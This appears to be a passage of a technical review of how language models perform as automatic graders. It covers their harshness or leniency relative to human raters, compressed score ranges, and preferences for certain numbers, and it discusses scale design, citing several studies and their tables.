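| ELLIPSE, phraseology | 0.66 | −0.74 | 0.49 | −1.07 | 0.39 |
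| ELLIPSE, conventions | 0.67 | −1.05 | 0.60 | −1.03 | 0.48 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 0.69 | −1.04 | 0.54 | −0.95 | 0.37 |
| DREsS, language | 0.79 | −0.50 | 0.72 | −0.62 | 0.72 |
| DREsS, organization | 0.93 | −0.24 | 0.76 | −0.40 | 0.74 |
| DREsS, content | 0.99 | +0.18 | 0.70 | +0.02 | 0.71 |

Llama was harshest on grammar and conventions, which it scored about one point lower than human raters did on a five-point scale, and it was slightly lenient on content. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model focuses on formal correctness, while human raters forgive mistakes as long as the message is clear. They also note that their prompts left out the writers' age and language background, which human graders routinely consider. Without that information, the model may grade learners by the standard of a native speaker. If so, adding a sentence about the writers to the prompt might make the scores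 less harsh, but they didn't test this.

An offset this large is easy to detect. On ELLIPSE, five essays with human scores were usually enough to show that a model was too harsh or too lenient. Llama's overall scores with the full rubric had an offset of only −0.05, and detecting it took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

Newer models also often score texts lower than people do. Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers with graded levels. On six of the seven, all three models gave lower levels on average than the human raters. On ELLIPSE, Luna matched the human level in 14.1% of cases, Gemini in 29.8% and DeepSeek in 15.0%, while a human rater matched the others in 51.4%. Rao and Callison-Burch think this pattern could come from conventions that the raters followed but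 the rubric didn't state.

Trained human raters rarely differ from one another as much as judge models do. On four sets of English essays, the most lenient and the harshest of Sunkavalli's eleven judge models were 15% to 33% of the score range apart, compared with about 1% for two trained raters. Eleven judges will tend to have a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations to correct for this. The judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much in severity as the trained raters.

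A judge model's severity can also change when its provider updates it. In the same study, an upgrade within one model family moved the average score by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rewording the rubric considerably changed the ranking of judges by severity in English but left it largely intact in Portuguese. An offset measured with one version and prompt may therefore not hold for another.

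### Most judge models use a narrower range than people

The differences in spread are more consistent. In the essay table, Llama's scores have a smaller standard deviation than the human scores in all twenty comparisons. Consensus scores are often averages, which vary less than individual scores, so a comparison with single raters would probably show an even larger gap.

The spread of a model's scores can change independently of their average offset from human ratings. For overall scores on ASAP 2.0, prompting with the full rubric raised the model's standard deviation from 0.72 to 0.91, close to the human 1.01, and nearly eliminated the offset. For grammar on ELLIPSE, the same kind of prompt made the model slightly less harsh but reduced its standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.37, about half the human figure. The model's mean moved closer to the human mean in both cases, so comparing means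 alone would miss the loss of spread on ELLIPSE.

The compression is much more severe in the peer review study, where the models' standard deviations were between 26% and 42% of the reviewers'. Some of this probably comes from the classifier, which estimates a probability for each of the ten possible ratings. The final ratings are fractional (one paper got 6.74), as they would be if each were an average over these probabilities, and such averages vary less than whole ratings do. Even GPT-4o-mini's ratings, which varied very little, were somewhat informative about acceptance. The conference had accepted 47.7% of the papers that these ratings placed in the top 30%, compared with 31.9% of all papers in the test set.

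*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) seems to show the reverse. A judge model and human participants rated how much social bias a chatbot's answers showed. People tended to give higher scores than the judge where it scored low, and slightly lower scores where it scored high, which the paper describes as compression in the human results.

That comparison can't establish which side is compressed. Suppose two raters' scores have the same mean and spread and correlate at 0.5. Texts that one rater scores 2 points above the average will get, on average, only 1 point above it from the other. So whether the texts are sorted by the judge's scores or by people's, the other set of scores will look compressed. Comparing the standard deviations avoids this problem. The same paper also compares individuals, which is fairer, and the difference between a person's scores and the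 judge's was distributed much like the difference between two people's.

### Leniency or a pull to the middle?

A lenient judge adds roughly the same amount to every score. A judge with central tendency, psychologists' term for a pull toward the middle of the scale, scores bad texts too high and good texts too low. On a scale from 0 to 10, a judge that is lenient by 2 points turns human scores of 2, 5 and 8 into 4, 7 and 10. A judge that halves every score's distance from the middle turns them into 3.5, 5 and 6.5. Both judges are too generous on average when most of the texts are poor, but the second looks harsh when most are good.

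One can write the model's average score $m$ for texts with the human score $h$ as

$$m = c + \ell + b\,(h - c),$$

where $c$ is the middle of the scale, $\ell$ is the leniency there, and $b$ is below 1 if the model has a pull to the middle. The slope has to be read with care, because a regression line through the scores has a slope of

$$b = r \times \frac{\text{SD of the model's scores}}{\text{SD of the human scores}},$$

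where $r$ is the correlation between the two. A slope of 0.5 can come from a model that ranks the texts perfectly but uses half the range. It can equally come from one that uses the full range and agrees only moderately with people about which texts are good.

The reviewers' mean rating in the peer review study was 5.13, just below the middle of the scale at 5.5. Every model's mean was above 5.5. If the models had only compressed their ratings toward the middle, their means would have fallen between 5.13 and 5.5, so they were also lenient. The untrained models, GPT-4o-mini and QwQ-32B, often gave ratings between 6.5 and 7, while most of GUIDE-7B's were between 5.5 and 6. The human ratings were spread much more evenly.

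The clearest evidence that models shift scores toward the middle of the scale comes from images rather than texts. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score drawings of a clock, a common test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. They selected 100 drawings for each human score, except 0, which had only 97, so the human scores were spread almost evenly. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet gave fewer 0s and 5s than the human raters, and more 1s and 4s. Imperfect agreement alone wouldn't make the extreme scores rarer overall.

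The prompt described all six levels, and showing GPT-5 five scored drawings for each level did not remove the effect. Image classifiers trained on such drawings came much closer to the flat distribution. GPT-5 was still within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, about as often as the best classifier, but this measure can't detect a judge that gives 4s to drawings that humans scored 5.

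The experts who rated SummEval's summaries mostly gave high marks for consistency. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 very often gave the summaries relatively low consistency scores, although it used a scale from 1 to 10. Errors near the top of a scale can only lower a score, so a judge that makes mistakes of any kind will have a lower average than people who nearly always give top marks.

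GPT-4 may have rated consistency lower than people did because it gave that score right after its coherence score, in the same answer. Its scores for the two correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores. GPT-4 seems to have let its judgment of coherence affect its consistency scores, so a summary with clumsy transitions also got a low score for factual support. These results contradict the idea that models always rate higher than people, but they don't show much about how strictly GPT-4 would judge consistency by itself.

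### When most of the texts really are good

A high, lopsided score distribution may be correct. If nine out of ten texts deserve the top score, a good judge will give it to nine out of ten. This possibility is harder to rule out when people haven't rated the texts. In the peer review study, the human ratings varied widely, so the papers can't all have deserved a 6.

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 rate about 7,400 documents, continuations and summaries in nine languages. It scored linguistic acceptability, content quality and how well the text fulfilled the task, each from 0 to 2. Three human annotators also rated every text. GPT-4 gave a 2 in most cases, even when the annotators disagreed or gave lower scores. For Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the annotators disagreed in 26%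 of cases, and GPT-4 almost never gave a 0 or a 1 in those cases.

A 2 can still be the best guess when annotators disagree, for example when two give a 2 and the third gives a 1. But when they give a 0, a 1 and a 2, the middle score is 1, and a judge that almost never gives a 1 will miss such cases. More detailed instructions may have slightly reduced GPT-4's tendency to score generously, but they did not remove it. The application that wrote the texts also used GPT-4, so a preference for its own writing could have contributed.

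Hada and colleagues acknowledge that human annotators also rated most of the texts positively. GPT-4's high agreement with the annotators could therefore mean that it recognised good texts, or only that it tends to give high scores and the texts happened to deserve them.

In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro to rate 246 articles from leading information systems journals on a scale from 1 to 10, using only the introduction and conclusion of each. The mean score was 8.3, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Scores ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, with a tail of low scores (skewness −1.08).

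They explain the narrow range by a "shrinkage bias". In their account, the true quality $w$ lies between 1 and 10, but the model squeezes it into an inner range from $H_l$ to $H_h$:

$$\hat{w} = H_l + \frac{H_h - H_l}{9}\,(w - 1).$$

If Gemini's scores move in steps of 0.1, two articles have to differ by at least $0.9/(H_h - H_l)$ in true quality to get different scores. This minimum is 0.1 with the full range of 9 points and 0.2 if the inner range is only 4.5 points wide.

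No human graded the articles, so Li and colleagues had to assume the true scores, and they considered means between 8 and 9 and minimums between 5 and 7. With a mean of 9 and a minimum of 5, the formula gives an inner range of 3.7 to 8.9, but Gemini's highest score was 9.6. With a mean of 8 and a minimum of 5, the range is 2.9 to 9.8, which includes that score, but then a true difference of 0.13 is enough to change the score. Under these assumptions, the shrinkage has to be mild, and the scores would be close together mostly because the articles are similarly good.

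The formula also can't explain the skew, since squeezing a distribution evenly leaves its skewness unchanged. If the account is right, the tail of low scores comes from the articles themselves. Gemini may still overrate articles like these, but testing that would require human grades or some weaker articles.

One can separate the two explanations by having the model rate texts whose human scores are spread evenly across the scale. The cluster of high scores should disappear if the original texts were simply good, and if it remains, the model is lenient. The clock study did this with drawings. An easier test is to look only at the texts in an existing collection that people rated poorly, if there are enough of them.

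Another way to test a model's ratings is to damage good texts on purpose. Hada and colleagues shuffled 10% of the words in a subset of their texts and had GPT-4 rate linguistic acceptability again. Its scores fell most often for summaries. No scores fell for documents written from a short prompt in Chinese or Japanese. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may be less sensitive in these languages, or that the languages' flexible word order may make shuffling less harmful. Native speakers would have to rate the shuffled texts to show which explanation is right.

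The dataset in *METAL* (2024) allows a better test because some of its summaries are bad by design, so a judge can't match the human ratings by always giving the top score. GPT-4 wrote the 1,000 summaries in ten languages under instructions to vary their quality, and native speakers rated them on five measures. Of the three judge models the paper compares, GPT-4 with detailed instructions came closest to the human ratings.

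The model should also rate the texts in the same groupings as the human raters. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) attributes generous ratings to most answers seeming strong when a model rates them alone. The SummEval annotators saw five summaries of an article together, which makes weak ones easier to spot. If a model is lenient with single summaries but not with the same groups of five, the leniency comes from the lack of comparison, not from a general tendency to avoid low scores.

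## Why models favour certain numbers

A judge model may well score a text too high when it has nothing to compare the text with, but that doesn't explain why it repeatedly gives 95 and almost never 96. Researchers have looked for the cause in post-training, in preferences for certain numbers that exist before the model is given any text, in the marks and ratings that people write, in how the prompt names and orders the scores, and in scores the model has already given. Several of these could affect the same judge.

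### Before and after post-training

Sato and colleagues suspected post-training because earlier work had found that it makes a model's output less varied. They had the base and tuned versions of four open models (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) score the same texts from 0 to 9. Each score was the average of ten outputs. The texts were 1,000 translations in each of seven language pairs and three sets of grammar corrections, one in English and two in Japanese. All of the texts had human ratings.

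The tuned models' scores for the translations clustered around 8, and their histograms had similar shapes across language pairs. The shape of the human ratings varied more, with excess kurtosis ranging from −1.24 for Estonian to English to 1.48 for English to German. The base models' scores were more varied than the tuned models'.

The table shows the kurtosis for English to German, where it rose most, and the correlation with the human ratings. The last two columns give the number of language pairs, out of seven, in which each figure rose.

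| Model | Kurtosis, base | Kurtosis, tuned | Correlation, base | Correlation, tuned | Pairs where kurtosis rose | Pairs where correlation rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Llama | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 21.05 or 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

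Qwen has two figures because the main results table gives 21.05, while two later tables give 4.21 for the same set-up. The 21.05 is identical to Llama's figure in the row above, so it is probably a copying error. Qwen's kurtosis rose whichever figure is correct.

English to German is far from typical. Kurtosis rose in only 15 of the 28 translation comparisons, and 12 of those involved Gemma or Mistral. It rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar corrections, though never above 14.13. Sato and colleagues also had the models rate word difficulty in nine languages, and kurtosis rose in 30 of those 36 comparisons.

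Kurtosis probably misses some of the concentration that post-training adds, so the 13 translation comparisons where it fell don't show that scores became less concentrated. For Romanian to English, tuning lowered Llama's kurtosis from 0.56 to −1.45, as would happen if the scores formed two separate clusters. But Sato and colleagues describe the tuned models' histograms for that language pair as heavily concentrated.

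Averaging ten outputs has the opposite effect and makes the base models look less concentrated than they may be. Suppose a base model ignores the text and gives an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. Its single scores take only two values and have an excess kurtosis of −1.83. Averages of ten such scores can take eleven values and roughly follow a bell curve, with an excess kurtosis of −0.18. Averaging does not smooth the scores of a tuned model that gives the same number ten times. The experiment therefore measures how consistently a model repeats itself as well as how strongly it prefers certain numbers. Sato and colleagues partly concede this when they suggest that the base models may seem unbiased only because they follow instructions poorly and answer more or less at random. Histograms of the single outputs would show how much of the difference remains without averaging.

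A more general problem is that a base model can hardly act as a judge. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of judge models on other criteria, but does not attribute the differences to changes in the models' knowledge of a field. Post-training makes a model able to judge and may also add knowledge, and the comparison can't separate these effects. The same problem applies to number preferences, because if a base model can't do the rating task, its output doesn't show which scores it would favour if it could.

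The 0–9 scale also limits what the experiment can show about round numbers. It has no equivalent of 95 and 96, and Sato and colleagues tried a 1–100 scale only with the tuned models. Their results are evidence that post-training concentrates scores, but they do not show where the preference for multiples of five comes from.

The tuned models' scores were also less concentrated for translations from Nepali and Sinhala. Sato and colleagues suggest that these languages are rarer in the post-training data, but translations from them may also vary more in quality.

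Within a language pair, models gave some texts the most common score more often than others. For English to German, Sato and colleagues calculated the share of each text's ten outputs that matched the most common score in the whole set. For every model but Gemma, that share was higher when the source and translation were more predictable to a language model (correlations of −0.19 to −0.31 with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is). The models may be biased toward familiar wording, or fluent translations may more often deserve the same high score.

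### Does concentration make a judge less accurate?

Tuned models were usually better judges despite their concentrated scores. Their scores correlated more strongly with the human ratings than the base models' did in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons and 8 of the 12 on grammar. All four translation exceptions came from Gemma, on the four language pairs where its scores had the highest kurtosis after tuning. This is the study's best evidence that extreme concentration reduces accuracy, because the model is the same throughout.

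Sato and colleagues rely more on a correlation of −0.60 between kurtosis and accuracy, which they report for both translation and grammar. They conclude that stronger bias goes with worse judging. Calculating the correlation from their printed results for the tuned models gives about −0.6 for both tasks, whichever figure one uses for Qwen, so it seems to pool all four models and all the languages or data sets. Differences between the models, or between the languages or data sets, could produce this correlation even if concentrated scores did not make judging worse.

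Llama and Qwen had lower kurtosis and higher accuracy than Gemma and Mistral on all seven language pairs, but they may just be better models that happen to spread their scores more. Human ratings also differed by language pair and were most peaked for English to German. When most translations are about equally good, even a good judge's scores will be concentrated and correlate only weakly with human ratings.

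The comparison between base and tuned models is also evidence against a link between lower kurtosis and higher accuracy, since tuning often raised both. Sato and colleagues recommend using kurtosis to choose a judge when no human ratings are available, but it would often pick the worse judge when comparing their own base and tuned models. It may work better among tuned models, though four models are too few to rely on.

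### Favourite numbers without a text

A model may prefer certain numbers before it sees any text to rate. This preference is its *number prior*, and researchers usually measure it by asking the model for a random number. If some numbers are then more likely than others, the cause must be the model or the wording of the request.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models, and four tuned versions of each, for random integers from 0 to 10. They collected 1,500 answers per model. The base models came much closer to choosing each number equally often, while the tuned versions strongly favoured 7. Meta's own tuned version gave 7 most of the time. Of the tuned versions, the one trained only on example answers, without preference tuning, was closest to uniform.

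But the base models already slightly favoured 7 over other numbers, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing preference. Even after West and Potts raised the temperature until the smaller tuned models' next-token probabilities had at least as much entropy as the base model's, the tuned models' numbers were less uniform than the base model's. Much of the extra randomness went into output that wasn't a valid number.

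*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* covers more models than the experiment by Sato and colleagues and avoids its averaging problem by calculating the probability of each answer directly. It measures how far the probabilities are from uniform, from 0 when they are all equal to a maximum of 0.967 for numbers from 1 to 30. All 15 tuned models were further from uniform than their base versions. The smallest increase was from 0.145 to 0.260. The largest was from 0.135 to 0.966, for Gemma 3 4B, because its tuned version put practically all of its probability on 17.

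Post-training made every model more predictable, but it didn't give them all the same favourite number. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 a probability of 17.8%, more than any other number, while the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99.3% and 17 almost none. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

Telling a model to avoid its most common number doesn't restore variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a tuned model asked for a number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

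These studies support the idea that post-training concentrates numerical answers, but on different numbers from the ones judge models favour. When picking a random number from 1 to 100, the base models in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* gave multiples of ten about as much probability as a uniform draw would. The tuned models gave them almost none, and they almost never picked 1 or 100. Judge models, however, give scores such as 80 and 90 far too often and frequently give the maximum. The prior behind their scores therefore can't be the one that appears in a plain random draw.

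### How the task changes the prior

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tried to measure a prior closer to the one used in judging. They asked five tuned models for random numbers on short scales (0–4, 0–5 and 1–5), with and without a description of the rating task before the request. For each number, they averaged the model's probabilities over ten differently worded requests. Averaging over all 100 wordings they had collected gave almost the same results.

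Without a task description, Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 7B, which was trained specifically for judging, favoured the highest numbers. Gemma 2 9B favoured both the lowest and the highest, while Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B tended to give 1. Qwen's and Mistral's preferences on the 1–5 scale, where 1 is the minimum, differed from their preferences on scales starting at 0.

Adding the task description changed the preferences considerably, so the numbers a model favours vary with the task. This may be why the same kind of model can avoid round numbers in a lottery and favour them in an assessment.

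Asato and colleagues' results for the ends of the scale are hard to reconcile with those of *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, in which tuned models almost never gave 1 or 5 when asked for a number from 1 to 5. Their most likely answer was 3 in 30 of 33 set-ups. Both studies include the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. A difference in method may explain the conflict. Asato and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the number tokens to add up to 1, even if the model would nearly always have begun its reply with a word such as "Sure". The measured preferences then describe replies that the model rarely gives. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* leaves out set-ups in which a bare number has less than a 10% chance.

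Asato and colleagues also found a case in which the prior failed to predict the scores. Five models rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers from 0 to 4. People gave 4 most often, but four of the five models gave 3 to most answers. The models had shown little preference for 3 in the random draws, so a correction based on those draws made 3 even more likely.

Asato and colleagues blame the models' limited ability. The wording of the prompt is another possible explanation. It reserves a 4 for a response that "perfectly and comprehensively" addresses the request, and describes a 3 as successful but able to be slightly more comprehensive. Nearly any answer could be more comprehensive, so a judge that takes the descriptions literally will give many 3s. When Kim and colleagues reserved the maximum score for a perfect answer, GPT-5-mini also seldom gave it to replies to open-ended chat requests.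 Softening the description of a 4 would be an easy test of this explanation.

### Marks and ratings in the training text

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and people like round numbers. Stureborg and colleagues call it an open question how models might inherit this preference. They remark that academic grading also leaves much of the range below 60 unused, which suggests school marks as a more specific source. They did not test this conjecture.

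Models may favour certain numbers because those numbers are common in their training text. The closest thing to a test of this concerns digits in arithmetic. In many real-world collections of numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. Under this pattern, called Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. *Benford's Curse* (2025) finds a similar skew in a public 22.4-terabyte training corpus. It then tests six open models on seven kinds of numerical problems in which every digit is equally common in the correct answers. The models produced small digits too often, a skew similar to the one in the corpus.

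The frequency of digits in training text may well affect the numbers a model writes. However, overall frequency does not correctly predict scores, because a judge that followed Benford's law on a 100-point scale would give many scores in the tens and twenties and few in the nineties. If training text is the cause, the relevant numbers must be those people write in particular situations, such as marking an essay or reviewing a product.

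Language models also favour round numbers in tasks other than scoring quality. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that when they recommend how to divide up an investment, between 89% and 100% of their percentages are multiples of five. Human advisers would probably round too, since nobody has a good reason to recommend 37% rather than 35%. With web search, the share of multiples of five fell to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 models, but only from 100% to 96% for GPT-4o. Other material in the context can therefore reduce rounding considerably, at least in some models.

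The investment results fit the idea that models reproduce the kind of number people would write in the same situation. People asked for a random number may avoid round ones because they don't look random, while people asked for an estimate or a mark round it off. But this explanation was devised to fit these results, and at least one of them still fits poorly. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the base models, which have learned only from pretraining text, did not avoid round numbers in random draws, and the avoidance appeared only after post-training. Post-training data could contain the human habit, but most of these models' developers have not published that data.

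School marks are a doubtful explanation for scores of 90 and 95. *CBEval* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) had a language model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, a task very close to school marking. The model favoured multiples of five, but its most common grade was 65. The paper reports that 65 was also the most common score in its other scoring experiments, which used different data and criteria. GPT-4, by contrast, gave most translations a 90 or 95.

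The conjecture that models favour marks common in their training data is too easy to fit to known favourites, since almost any round number above 50 is a typical mark somewhere. For example, 65 is near the pass mark in many American schools and a good mark at a British university. A real test would have to predict the favourites in advance. One could take a model with public training data, count the marks and ratings out of 100 in that data, and check whether the most common ones are also the model's favourites. A better test would be to train two small models on text with different marking conventions and compare their favourites. No published study appears to have done either.

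Shaikh and colleagues also found that round numbers can affect a model's choices when it only reads them. They had GPT-4o-mini choose between two stocks and varied the stated chance of a loss from 0% to 100%. The probability of its choice should have changed smoothly with the percentage, but it peaked at multiples of ten. The effect of round numbers is therefore probably not limited to when the model writes a score.

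### Renaming the scores

If a judge gives too many 4s because it is biased towards the token "4", renaming that level should remove the excess. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) replaced the scores 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. In separate tests, they kept the usual numbers but listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order. They also added a reference answer with its score. Five judge models, run at temperature 0, wrote feedback on a chatbot's answer before scoring it.

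The table shows the percentage of scores that differed from those under the standard prompt, for 2,780 answers from BiGGen Bench, one of their four collections.

| Judge model | Listed from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | With a reference answer scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
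| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

Changes that shouldn't matter altered between a sixth and almost half of the scores. Most of the changed scores moved by a single point. With letters, GPT-4o's changed scores moved by 1.2 points on average.

Although individual answers' scores moved up or down, the overall score distributions mostly stayed the same. Under the standard prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers, and GPT-4o and Mistral Small favoured 4. Li and colleagues found that the new names and order had some effect on these preferences but didn't fundamentally change them, except in Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge.

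The larger judges seem to favour a level of the scale, such as second from the top, whatever its label. A preference for the digit 4 can't explain the results with letters and Roman numerals, because neither scale contains that digit. The letter results might reflect marking habits, since B is a common grade, but such habits are unlikely to explain the Roman numeral results because hardly anyone marks essays that way.

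This seems to contradict the experiment in which GPT-5-mini kept giving 7.0 after the top of the range had moved to 7.2, but the prompts were very different. Li and colleagues' prompt describes all five levels, so each level keeps its meaning when it is renamed. The range from 6.2 to 7.2 came without any descriptions, which left the model little basis for choosing a score except the number itself. Preferences for particular numbers may therefore be strongest where the prompt leaves the values undefined, as it usually does on a 100-point scale. Renaming the points of a long scale would test this, but Li and colleagues didn't do that.

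The percentages Li and colleagues report also lack a baseline. The judges wrote feedback before scoring, and any small edit to the prompt can change the feedback and therefore the score. If replacing a word in the instructions with a synonym also altered 18% of GPT-4o's scores, the effect of using letters would have nothing to do with how the scores are named. The higher figures, such as Qwen3-8B's 46.2% for reversing the order, are less likely to be noise. Li and colleagues leave the causes open.

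Adding a scored reference answer had the largest effect on most of the judges. When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models tended to give similar scores to the answers they were judging. A reference scored 5 changed many individual scores but didn't pull the distribution toward 5 in the same way. The pull could come from the number in the prompt or from the example, which shows the judge what a 2 or a 3 looks like. Attaching the wrong score to the same reference answer could separate these two explanations.

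### Scores the model has already given

The model's own earlier scores can have a similar effect. A language model writes each token based on everything before it, so when it rates several qualities in one answer, the first score is part of the input for the second. Psychologists call it *anchoring* when an earlier number pulls a later judgment toward it.

When GPT-4 scored coherence and consistency in one answer, the two scores had a correlation of 0.979, so one accounted for about 96% of the variance in the other. The figure for the human ratings was about 10%. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the human consistency scores were nearly all high, and such limited variation weakens their correlation with coherence. Most of the gap still needs explaining, because coherence and consistency are supposed to be different qualities.

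The correlation alone doesn't show that the first score influenced the second, because GPT-4 may have formed one overall impression of each summary and based both scores on it. The scores would then agree even if the model gave them in separate answers. Stureborg and colleagues came closer to testing this with GPT-3.5 by moving coherence to different places in the list of four qualities. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came last. Earlier scores seem to interfere, but only slightly. A more decisive test would replace the model's first score with a different one and let the model continue.

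When a model rates several qualities in the same answer, anchoring can spread a favourite number from one score to the next. Asking for one quality at a time avoids this. But anchoring can't be the source of the favourite numbers, because about half of GPT-4's translation scores were 95 even though it gave them one at a time, with no earlier score in the answer.

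## How many levels a wider scale really adds

A wider scale may add little information if a judge model still gives most texts one of a few scores. Going from 1–5 to 0–100 raises the number of available scores from 5 to 101. How much information this adds depends on how many of the new scores the model uses, and on whether it uses them to separate better texts from worse ones.

Gondara and colleagues had three judge models score the same 15,406 chatbot answers under prompts that differed only in the final instruction, which asked for an accept-or-reject verdict, a rating from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. The table gives the effective number of levels ($D_1$) and the rank correlation with GPT-4's ratings of the same answers.

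| Judge model | Levels, accept/reject | Levels, 1–5 | Levels, 0–100 | Correlation, accept/reject | Correlation, 1–5 | Correlation, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 0.636 | 0.685 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.0 | 3.8 | 12.4 | 0.603 | 0.680 | 0.708 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 1.9 | 4.3 | 10.6 | 0.517 | 0.427 | 0.532 |

The models effectively used two to three times as many levels on the 0–100 scale as on the 1–5 scale. Each doubling of the effective number of levels adds one bit of entropy, and the wider scale added 1.0 bit for DeepSeek, 1.3 for Nemotron and 1.7 for Qwen. DeepSeek would have gained 4.5 bits if it had used all 101 values equally often.

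Even these figures are upper limits, because entropy measures all variation in the scores, including variation unrelated to quality. Nemotron, whose scores agreed least with the reference, had more effective levels than DeepSeek on the 0–100 scale.

Some arithmetic shows why extra levels improve accuracy so little. Suppose a judge's unrounded scores follow a bell curve, and it sorts the texts into levels that each hold the same number of texts. Each level's value is the average unrounded score within it. These values correlate with the unrounded scores at 0.80 for two levels, 0.93 for four, 0.95 for five and 0.98 for ten. Sorting multiplies the judge's correlation with human scores by the same factor. If the unrounded scores correlate with human scores at 0.50, the correlation is therefore 0.46 with four levels and 0.49 with ten. Adding more levels can't raise it above 0.50, because a finer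 scale doesn't change the unrounded scores, where most of the error lies.

The gains from the wider scale for DeepSeek (5%) and Qwen (4%) are about the size this predicts. Nemotron's results don't fit, because its five-point ratings agreed with the reference less than its accept-or-reject verdicts did. Something other than lost detail must have made those ratings worse. The reference is another language model, so the gains may not carry over to agreement with people.

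Gondara and colleagues also used DeepSeek's scores to pick training data for a small language model. When they kept the highest-scoring half, data picked on either numerical scale produced better models than randomly chosen data, according to all four evaluator models. No scoring format beat another under more than one evaluator, but the experiment could easily have missed win-rate differences smaller than three to five percentage points.

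### Five, ten or a hundred points

Much of the advice to use ten points comes from an older comparison. Stureborg and colleagues wanted fewer ties between summaries, so they tried several ways of giving GPT-4 more scores to choose from. They compared scores from a June 2023 version of the model with the SummEval experts' scores using Kendall's correlation, which depends on how often two raters put a pair of texts in the same order. The figures are averages over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

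| Scale | Possible scores | Correlation, one score at temperature 0 | Possible averages | Correlation, average of ten at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 0.339 | 41 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5 with "strong" or "weak" | 13 | 0.369 | 121 | 0.373 |
| 1 to 5 in thirds | 13 | 0.413 | 121 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 0.428 | 91 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 0.383 | 991 | 0.379 |

For single scores, the 10-point scale did best, and the 100-point scale's result was about halfway between those of the 10-point and 5-point scales. The number of possible scores can't be the whole explanation. In the second row, a "strong 4" counts as 4.33 and a "weak 5" as 4.67, values the model could write directly in the third row. Yet the two rows differ by 0.044, almost the same as the gap between the 10-point and 100-point scales. How the prompt asks for finer distinctions seems to matter as much as how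 many it allows.

The best scale also depended on which quality GPT-4 was rating. The 100-point scale had the highest correlation for coherence, at 0.463, but for relevance it reached only 0.339, compared with 0.462 for the 10-point scale. Stureborg and colleagues could not explain this and took it as a warning that settings that suit one quality may not suit another.

The ten-score averages are harder to compare with the single scores because they also differ in temperature. Averaging helped the plain 1–5 scale a good deal but made the 1–10 scale worse, and Stureborg and colleagues suspect that the higher temperature caused the decline. The temperature is constant within the last column, where the five scales lie within 0.024 of one another and the plain 1–5 scale comes first. So ten points have an advantage over five only in single scores. Once averaging gives the short scale some intermediate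 values, the longer scales add nothing.

This table has led to opposite conclusions. Stureborg and colleagues, who ran the experiment, conclude that finer scoring improves performance, while Sato and colleagues cite it as evidence that a wider range lowers accuracy. Each conclusion fits one part of the first column of correlations.

Rating how relevant a document is to a search query is a similar task. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o do this on ten public collections, using scales with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 levels, then sorted the documents by score. It measured the order of the top ten results with NDCG@10, which is 1 for a perfect order. The average across the collections was 0.527 with two levels, 0.558 with three, 0.568 with five, 0.574 with seven and 0.571 with eleven.

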